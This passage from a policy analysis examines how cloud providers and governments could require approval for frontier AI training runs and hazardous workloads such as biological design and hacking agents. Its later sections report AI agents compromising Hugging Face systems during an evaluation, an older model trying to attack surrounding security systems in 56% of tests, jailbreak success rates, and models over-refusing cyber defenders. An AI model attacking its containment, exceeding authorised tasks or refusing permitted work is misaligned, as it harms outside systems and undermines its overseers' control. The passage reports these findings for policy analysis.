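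The ban has an exception. In its May terms, AWS let customers resell Reserved Instances, which are longer commitments to a type of machine, through its own marketplace. It collected buyers' names and addresses there, so it knew who had taken over each commitment. AWS gives no reason for banning other resales, but its terms also forbid customers to manipulate the price of Capacity Blocks, so it may mainly want to stop speculators from buying up scarce machines.

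The ban would help an approval rule by making it more likely that the approved customer is the actual user. It leaves a gap, because a company that trains models for clients on machines it has reserved is arguably selling a service rather than the reservation. The words "or let their end users use them" in the draft clause would cover those clients, but the provider would depend on the company to ask them what they were doing.

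AWS's limits on quantity may be more useful. According to its documentation, AWS allows a customer up to 256 machines across all their Capacity Blocks. With eight H100s in each machine, that is 2,048 chips, which would need almost four years to perform 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Anyone who wants to complete a training run of that size on AWS in a reasonable time therefore has to make some other arrangement, and AWS could ask about their training plans then.

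AWS's terms would support asking customers about training runs. Customers must give accurate and complete information when they ask for higher usage limits, and must supply any material about their content that AWS reasonably requests to check compliance. A false declaration about a training run would therefore already breach the contract.

### Who approves, on what evidence and by when

The draft clause makes the provider the approver. The provider has a commercial interest in saying yes, and the developer would have to show its plans to a company that may sell a competing model. AWS promises not to use a customer's content or individual usage data to compete with that customer, but a developer would find this hard to verify. A government agency would be a more obvious approver, though it would need staff who understand frontier training. An outside auditor could also review the plan, so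 that the provider would only have to check the auditor's certificate.

Any of these approvers would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. Developers can forecast some of a model's general performance from smaller runs, but they are much worse at predicting specific dangerous abilities. Before training, an approver can look at how the developer protects its models from theft, what its previous model could do, which tests the developer will run during training, and which results would make it stop.

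The standard for passing is harder to settle. If a developer only has to show good security and a sensible testing plan, every competent developer will pass, however dangerous its model turns out to be. If it must show that the model won't cause a catastrophe, nobody can pass, because nobody knows how to prove that in advance. A middle option is to approve the run in stages. For example, the approver could permit the first 3 × 10^25 FLOP and allow the rest only after seeing test results from the unfinished model. This would also deal with runs that grow, since the developer would have to come back anyway.

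The approver would also need a deadline. In the earlier example, the chips cost $960,000 a day, so leaving them idle for a 30-day review would cost the customer about $29 million. A customer could apply before renting anything, but AWS lets customers book Capacity Blocks at most eight weeks ahead and doesn't refund them. If approval took three months, customers of such a product would have to either pay before they had an answer or lose the chance to book the machines.

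The rule would have to state what happens if the approver doesn't answer. Under American merger law, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then usually wait 30 days, after which they can go ahead unless the government asks for more information. An AI rule built this way would stop a run only if the approver had enough staff to object in time. If no answer meant refusal, an understaffed approver could halt large training runs across the industry by failing to respond.

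Even with all this settled, a contract clause wouldn't reach developers that train on their own chips. Only a law could do that.

### American attempts to regulate compute providers

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 covered both AI developers and chip owners. Companies that planned to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP had to report their training activities, security measures and test results to the government. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, about 100,000 H100s at the speed used in the earlier example, had to report its location and total computing power. The order did not require developers or cluster owners to wait for approval. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

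The order also led to the Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers. Cloud companies would have had 15 days to report a large training run, with details of its computing, expected dates and security, according to ChinaTalk. American providers would have had to impose the same duties on foreign resellers. Commerce could also have ordered providers to cut off a person or country linked to malicious cyber activity. Providers would have had up to 180 days to comply, and each restriction would have lapsed after 365 days unless Commerce extended it.

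The proposal left out the order's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and its only technical figure was a model size of at least "tens of billions of parameters". Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a five-hundredth of the order's threshold. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version. The proposal's identity checks also relied on an order Trump signed in 2021, so revoking Biden's order removed only part of their legal basis.

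SB 1047 came closest to regulating large training runs through the companies that rent out the chips. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. If a customer used enough computing to train such a model, the operator of the cluster would have had to:

- collect the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a model covered by the bill;
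- repeat the checks each time the customer used that much computing;
- record the internet addresses from which the customer managed the machines, and keep records of its checks for seven years;
- be able to shut down everything the customer was using to train or run models.

The bill required the operator to have a shutdown capability but didn't specify when to use it or require the operator to approve the run. Developers could begin training once they had met their own duties, which included writing a safety protocol and having a way to shut the model down.

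SB 1047's cost condition would have weakened its compute threshold as chip-hour prices fell. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs $139 million at $2 per chip-hour, but below about $1.44 it would cost less than $100 million and escape the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, though smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model would be used in risky settings.

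In May 2025, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, issued guidance that depended on what AI models would be used for. It warned suppliers that they may need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will train models for companies from China or certain other countries, and that the models will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning also covered data centres that already had the chips and Americans who helped with the training. BIS set no minimum amount of computing, so a small run could need a licence even though a huge one for a shopping website would not. BIS based the guidance on existing rules and does not appear to have withdrawn it.

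### Renting chips that a company may not buy

American export controls stop Chinese companies from buying many advanced AI chips, but in July 2026 it was generally still legal for them to rent the same chips from data centres in South-East Asia and the Middle East. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the controls cover the transfer of goods, software and technology, and that a customer who rents computing usually receives none of these.

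The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over such rentals. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. It sets no compute threshold and names no countries, leaving BIS to decide whom to restrict and how. The think tank IAPS argued in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. An earlier version, introduced in 2024, stalled in the Senate, and this one was still pending there in mid-November 2026, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* reported. It will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

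Two House members introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. It would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). One sponsor said companies needed "legal clarity" to do this. The bill doesn't seem to have advanced since.

BIS then acted without the Remote Access Security Act. It announced an interim rule on 15 November 2026, which took effect four days later, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) records. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that they will go to a data centre giving Chinese or other listed companies access to a large amount of computing. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations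 a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100 with 16-bit numbers this gives:

1,000 × 16 = 16,000

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so BIS's threshold is far below the scale of frontier training. The threshold is also based on how fast the customer can compute, not how much it has computed, so nobody has to add up operations or decide when a run began.

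The rule deals with several of the gaps in the draft clause. It counts capacity across data centres that share work and includes access through an intermediary, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A data centre abroad that already has the chips needs a licence when it starts to sell this kind of access. Companies already selling it have 90 days to get one, until about 17 February 2027. A supplier can't avoid the rule by not asking, because "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and a data centre's refusal to answer questions is a warning sign that the supplier must resolve. The rule also covers rented computing used to train models that the developer then provides to the listed companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

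BIS made an exception for only one kind of workload, commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or posts to users. Companies don't need a licence for these systems but must tell BIS when they rely on the exception, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). This is the reverse of a mining clause, because the government restricts the customer and permits one class of work.

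The rule goes further than any earlier licensing system for computing. It is a poor precedent for judging the danger of training runs, because the need for a licence depends on nationality. An American company can train a model of any size without one.

Its legal basis is also uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that providing computing was not an export, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. When the bill's Senate sponsors introduced it, the Office of Senator Dave McCormick (2025) published a statement saying that BIS "has no authority to require a license" for this kind of access. A data centre that loses a valuable customer could quote the statement in court.

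### Laws that apply to developers

The EU AI Act, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties on the developer, regardless of who owns the chips. They therefore cover training in Google's own data centres as well as on rented clusters, and compute providers don't have to identify large training runs.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. A developer that has planned such a run may therefore have to give notice before the run starts. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can require the developer to restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market, but the developer doesn't need the Commission's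 consent to begin training.

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no duties for operators of computing clusters. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar rules for large developers but gives them 72 hours to report an incident.

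| Measure | Compute threshold | Who has duties | Approval before training? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP; clusters of 10^20 operations a second | Developers and cluster owners | No, reports only | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Commerce's 2024 proposal | No FLOP figure | US cloud companies and their foreign resellers | No, but Commerce could have ordered cut-offs | No sign of a final rule |
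| SB 1047 | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Developers and cluster operators | No | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| BIS guidance of May 2025 | None | Chip suppliers, foreign data centres and Americans who help them | A licence for some military or weapons-related training | No sign of withdrawal |
| Remote Access Security Act | None | BIS would decide | BIS could require licences | House passed it; still in the Senate in mid-November |
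| Cloud Security Act | None | None; reporting is voluntary | No | No sign of progress since June 2026 |
| BIS rule of November 2026 | 12 million units of processing performance | Chip suppliers and data centres abroad | A licence to supply certain foreign companies | In force |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Developers | No, notice only | In force |
| SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Developers | No | In force |
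| RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Large developers | No | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Laws for developers rely on the developer to count its own computing and report it. A compute provider could check this with little effort. Before releasing 20,000 chips in Europe, for example, the provider could ask the customer to prove that it had notified the Commission, or to state that the model's training would stay below 10^25 FLOP. None of the three laws requires this check, but a provider could add it to its contract.

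### The case for a legal mandate, and the replies

The main argument for a law is that it can do things no contract can. It can cover developers with their own chips, let an agency add up a developer's use across several providers and draw on intelligence that no cloud company has, and punish a false declaration with more than the loss of an account. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) makes a narrower version of this case, urging senators to pass the bill so that BIS can fully enforce its existing controls on chips.

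Regulation has been slow. ChinaTalk's Jordan Schneider complained in January 2024 that Commerce had taken 480 days after its October 2022 chip controls to propose anything on cloud access. The rule didn't take effect until November 2026, more than four years after those controls. In the meantime, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, then announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce it.

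A private company can act sooner, especially when it expects a law. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia has begun requiring partners to provide 51% of their services to non-Chinese clients, and to join its tracking system if they want to remain official partners. Nvidia did this under political pressure, while warning its customers about the Remote Access Security Act. The terms depend on who the customers are rather than on whether their work is dangerous, but they are an example of a supplier restricting AI computing by contract before Congress had acted.

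Opponents of a mandate point to its cost. Mondaq warns that treating remote access as an export could badly disrupt cloud companies, which have built their compliance systems for nearly twenty years on the assumption that it is not one. Under the November rule, suppliers must also keep records of how foreign data centres check their own customers. A domestic rule for runs above 10^26 FLOP would involve far fewer customers. Waiting for approval would cost those customers much more than the paperwork, though they could use some of the idle chips for inference.

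A mandate might also protect the largest developers from competition, since they can afford lawyers and have dealt with regulators before. This is a minor problem at today's prices, because no small company spends $139 million on one run. But if the price of computing fell by three-quarters, the same run would cost about $35 million, and a fixed threshold would cover many more companies. An approver would have to raise the threshold to keep the burden on only the largest developers. Raising it would be a mistake if the danger depended on what a model could do, because a run of 10^26 FLOP would be no safer at the lower price.

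Customers could respond by moving abroad. ChinaTalk expected that foreign cloud services could often replace American ones, in which case the United States might do better to keep the customers and monitor them. It also noted that anyone rich enough to pay for frontier training can afford shell companies and false identities. A purely domestic approval rule would have both problems, and a developer could move its computing abroad without moving its staff.

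BIS's November rule regulates the chips wherever they are. A data centre in Malaysia that uses chips covered by the controls needs an American licence to sell more than a certain amount of computing to a Chinese company, and Jones Day notes that the rule has no exemption for foreign products with only a small American component. BIS also began requiring licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk that buyers there would pass them on. In principle, the United States could attach a condition about large training runs to the same chips. This would work only as long as developers had no good alternative to those chips. Tom's Hardware expects Chinese companies to look for replacements if they lose access to rented Nvidia chips, and a developer that found one would no longer need an American licence.

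## Refusing specific hazardous AI workloads

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that a small, specialised model could be as dangerous as a large one. A rule could instead name the hazardous work, as a mining clause names mining, and apply whatever the model's size. The obvious candidates are using AI models to design biological sequences and using AI agents to attack computer systems. Both need far less computing than a frontier training run, so a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss them. But many more customers can afford this work, and a provider couldn't check every customer by hand.

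### Models that design biological sequences

A biological sequence is the order of units in a strand of DNA or a protein, which scientists write as a string of letters. A design model learns from a large collection of natural sequences, much as a language model learns from text, and then proposes new ones. Drug companies and universities use these models to search for medicines, vaccines and industrial enzymes. But somebody could also use one to help make a pathogen or toxin more harmful. A design can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it in a laboratory, which takes skill and equipment.

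Biden's now-revoked executive order set its threshold for these models at 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of its general threshold. At the speed and price in the earlier H100 example, a training run of that size would cost about $139,000, and a customer with 64 chips could finish it in 45 days. Evo 2, a DNA model released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters. That took roughly 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost $3.1 million at the same price. As a precaution, its developers left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data. Running a trained model takes much less computing, and a single server is usually enough.

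A harmful project could use the same software, chips and even model as a search for a new medicine. The two would differ in what their biological sequences are for. A provider that opened the customer's files would still need a biologist to interpret them, and the biologist might not be sure of the sequences' purpose.

### Agents that attack computers

A hacking agent uses an AI model to look for weaknesses in a computer system, try to exploit them and choose the next step based on the results. Companies pay for this kind of work on their own systems, where it is called penetration testing. But a capable agent could also let one criminal attack many organisations at once, or attack systems that would otherwise be too difficult.

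According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's GPT-6 Astra model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI based this on its own benchmarks and on expert-led tests, in which the model broke out of a hardened web browser.

The customer doesn't have to train anything. A server with eight H100s costs about $16 an hour at the price given earlier, and running at full speed for a week it would perform 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1/20,000 of 10^26. If the agent queries a model hosted by another company, the customer needs only a cheap virtual machine to carry out the commands, and the provider renting out that machine might see no AI work.

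An authorised test and a crime can involve the same tools and steps. They differ in whether the target's owner agreed. A test can also turn into an attack without the customer intending it, as happened when OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation called ExploitGym.

OpenAI later used the hardest tasks from that evaluation to test whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. So a provider could approve an honest customer with a legitimate purpose and still end up hosting an attack.

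### What the current terms forbid

AWS, Microsoft and Google mostly deal with these hazards through purpose rules, which forbid work because it is meant to cause harm or does cause harm, whatever software the customer runs. A workload-class rule on biological design, by contrast, would apply equally to a cancer laboratory and a terrorist.

The acceptable use policies of AWS (2021), Microsoft and Google Cloud apply to all their cloud services. The companies have additional rules for their own AI services: AWS's Responsible AI Policy (2025), Microsoft's AI code of conduct (revised April 2025) and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024).

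| Provider | Forbidden on all services, including rented machines | Also forbidden on the provider's AI services |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Illegal activity; promoting serious harm; violating the security of any computer or network | Harming people; getting round safety filters; lethal weapons without human control |
| Microsoft | Anything the law prohibits; trying to gain unauthorised access to any device or network; spreading malware | Use that can harm people or society; content that supports unlawful cyberattacks |
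| Google | Illegal activity; violating other people's rights; distributing viruses | Content that facilitates malware or disrupts anyone's infrastructure; instructions for making illegal substances |

Criminal hacking would break all three companies' rules. Google Cloud's clause on unauthorised access protects only its own services and equipment, so an attack on another company would have to come under its other bans, such as those on illegal activity and viruses.

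None of these policies mentions biological design. Their bans on illegal activity cover developing a biological weapon, but a lawful researcher can do biological design work without asking permission. The weapons clause in Google Cloud's policy applies only to customers of Google Maps Platform.

Microsoft's AI code also bans some classes of workload. It forbids customers to infer people's emotions from their faces or voices, and bans facial recognition by or for state and local police in the United States. Both rules apply whether or not the work would do harm. Like Google's ban on deepfakes in Colab, they show that a cloud company will refuse a whole class of AI work. But the code covers only Microsoft's own AI services, so it would not apply to a customer who rented an ordinary Azure machine and installed their own facial recognition model.

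### What a provider can check from outside

A rule against a class of workload is easier to enforce than a rule against a purpose only if the provider can detect that class from outside the customer's machine. Providers can detect mining this way because miners connect to mining pools. But a model that learns from proteins can have much the same structure as one that learns from English, so a provider that measures power and network traffic may not be able to tell biological design from language modelling.

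Hacking agents are easier to notice because they have to connect to their targets. A provider can see a machine probing thousands of outside addresses, but not whether the owners gave permission. Often it will find out only when an owner complains. An agent that attacks a simulated network inside the customer's own account may leave no trace outside it, but it doesn't harm outsiders either.

### Reading requests to a hosted model

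A customer who rents a machine chooses the software, but a provider that sells access to a hosted model runs the model itself. Requests and answers pass through the provider's system, so the provider can check what the customer asks for, which it can't do from a bill or a power meter.

Amazon Bedrock is AWS's service for hosted models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. According to an earlier version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, classifiers labelled requests and answers by type of harm and level of confidence, and AWS used the results to look for repeated misuse without anyone reading the content. AWS could also run the classifiers on models that customers had fine-tuned through Bedrock, and a fine-tuning job could fail if automated tests found that the model's responses broke the terms set by the original model's developer. AWS was therefore already prepared to refuse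 some small training jobs because of what the resulting model would do.

AWS changed its terms on 9 June 2026 (ConductAtlas, 2026). For certain models, it would store requests and answers for up to 30 days to detect violations, and could review them if it found a possible violation. Customers of some Anthropic models also had to let AWS send their content to Anthropic for abuse detection. AWS wrote in its documentation that month that those models would be unavailable until customers chose a setting that allowed this sharing.

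The sharing requirement lasted only 12 weeks. AWS deleted it from the terms of 1 September, according to a later comparison by ConductAtlas. In the current version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, from its European documentation, AWS says it doesn't share retained content with the companies that made the models. What it retains depends on the model:

| Model on Bedrock | What AWS retains for abuse detection | How AWS checks it |
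|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All requests and answers, for up to 30 days | Automatically, with possible review by AWS staff |
| OpenAI's models, except four open-weight ones | Requests and answers that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days | Automatically |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | No stored content to check |

Some large customers are exempt from retention for the two Fable models until the end of 2026. AWS blocks requests from everyone else unless they choose a setting that permits human review. AWS is inconsistent about how much its staff may read. Its page on abuse detection limits human review to flagged content, but *Data retention* says AWS may review any request to these models.

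AWS also explains there that some developers require human review as a condition of offering their models, and that Anthropic decides which customers can avoid having their Claude requests retained. Here the developers pressed for customers to be inspected, and AWS carried out the inspection. An AI developer can evidently persuade a hyperscaler to monitor paying customers, at least when the hyperscaler wants to sell the developer's model.

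Retention makes it possible to look at a series of requests. Fifty questions about a protein or a software flaw from the same account may point to misuse, even if each one could be innocent on its own. If AWS suspects a violation, it can ask the customer what they are doing and suspend their access if they don't answer. AWS still needs expertise to judge the reply, and customers with valuable secrets lose some privacy even if they never misuse anything. These checks may also cover AWS's own biology service, Amazon Bio Discovery, because Bedrock supplies its generative AI features.

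### Restricting who may use Astra's cyber skills

OpenAI instead limits GPT-6 Astra's most dangerous abilities to people it has approved. The general version can review code for security flaws and fix them, but refuses more advanced requests, such as demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI said on 1 September 2026 that it would first allow advanced cyber work for a small group of testers, then expand access through Daybreak Blue, part of its programme for defenders.

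OpenAI then released Astra to a limited set of Daybreak organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and software developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The version for Daybreak customers allowed common defensive tasks, but only certain partners had the most advanced capabilities, according to Fortune (2026).

This rule requires customers to get approval before using a capability. Anyone who wants to use Astra must go through OpenAI or a company it supplies, so OpenAI doesn't have to find hackers among the millions of people who rent computers. It can also give two customers different permissions on the same model.

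The control depends on the general version actually refusing. In OpenAI's tests with requests designed to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5%, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, somebody who tried ten times would succeed at least once with a probability of:

1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%

This probably overstates the risk, since when one attempt fails, similar ones tend to fail too. OpenAI also has separate classifiers to catch what the model doesn't refuse, and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

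OpenAI also monitors Astra's written reasoning and actions and can stop a task that appears to exceed what the user authorised. Campus Technology reported that this reasoning was harder to monitor under some adversarial conditions.

These precautions also hinder legitimate users. OpenAI warned that its checks might interrupt defensive work, long tasks and even work with no obvious connection to security. Leading models had already been refusing many requests from cyber defenders when OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Approval restored some of the access that the general restrictions had removed.

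### When the customer brings an open-weight model

Neither control works if the customer downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and runs it on a rented machine. The requests stay on that machine, so Bedrock's classifiers can't screen them. The customer doesn't need the developer's approval, and the developer can't close the account or withdraw the copy. If the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, somebody can train it further to comply.

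AWS exempts four of OpenAI's open-weight models from its retention rule but gives no reason. It may do so because a customer who objected to the rule could run the same models elsewhere.

The provider has only its billing records, network traffic, complaints and whatever the customer tells it. It can still cut off a machine that attacks other systems, as the acceptable use policies already allow. Restricting the strongest closed models may also give defenders time to repair flaws before an open-weight model can find them.

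Refusing workloads is less promising for biology, because several of the best-known design models, including Evo 2, are already open, and running them doesn't involve contacting a victim. Companies that make DNA to order may be better placed to catch a dangerous design, since they see what the customer wants to make, while a cloud company may see only that a server is busy. Many of these DNA companies check both the customer and the sequence.

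### Asking permission for a hazardous class

A provider could still adapt the old form of the mining clause:

> Customers may not use our services to train or run AI models that design biological sequences without our prior written approval.

As written, this would cover a vaccine company, a university course and a student improving an enzyme for washing powder. If a provider had 5,000 such customers and an expert spent three hours on each application, the reviews would take 15,000 hours, about a year's work for nine people. If the experts wrongly refused 1%, they would turn away 50 legitimate groups, probably many times the number of dangerous ones. New companies and independent scientists would be most likely to be wrongly refused, since they have no well-known institution to vouch for them.

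A narrower clause could cover only design work on pathogens and toxins that governments already control. This would exempt most drug research and give applicants a list to check. But it would miss new hazards not on the list, and the provider still couldn't tell from outside who was doing the work.

Cloud companies have some experience of judging customers' purposes. In 2022, Amazon told its shareholders that AWS had specialists in engineering, science, policy and law who assessed doubtful uses of its AI services, and that it had turned down customers whose plans would break its acceptable use policy. Judging biological research would require different specialists. AWS also sells its own biology service, so a drug company might not want to tell AWS about an unpublished project. The provider could instead accept approval from a university's biosafety committee or a government agency, and would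 then only have to check a certificate.

The record of who asked for approval may be more useful than the refusals. After a suspicious event, investigators could start with the customers who had declared relevant work. The rule would also let a provider act on less evidence, as mining bans do. If a provider learned from a tip that an unapproved customer was running a design model, it could suspend the job without proving that the customer meant to build a weapon.

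The record would be incomplete, since people planning something terrible have every reason not to ask. They could give a false description, use another provider or buy the few chips they need. A list of laboratories working on dangerous pathogens would also be valuable to a thief, so the provider should record as little technical detail as possible.

Approval makes more sense for hacking agents, because the provider can check which systems the agent is meant to attack and who has agreed to it. AWS stopped requiring approval for most ordinary security tests, but an agent that chooses its own next step is less predictable than a scanner. The customer could submit a list of permitted targets, and the provider could block the agent's connections to everything except those targets and a few approved outside services. The provider wouldn't have to read the agent's code or judge the customer's motives.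 The block would also restrain an agent that went beyond its instructions, unless the approved services gave it another way out.
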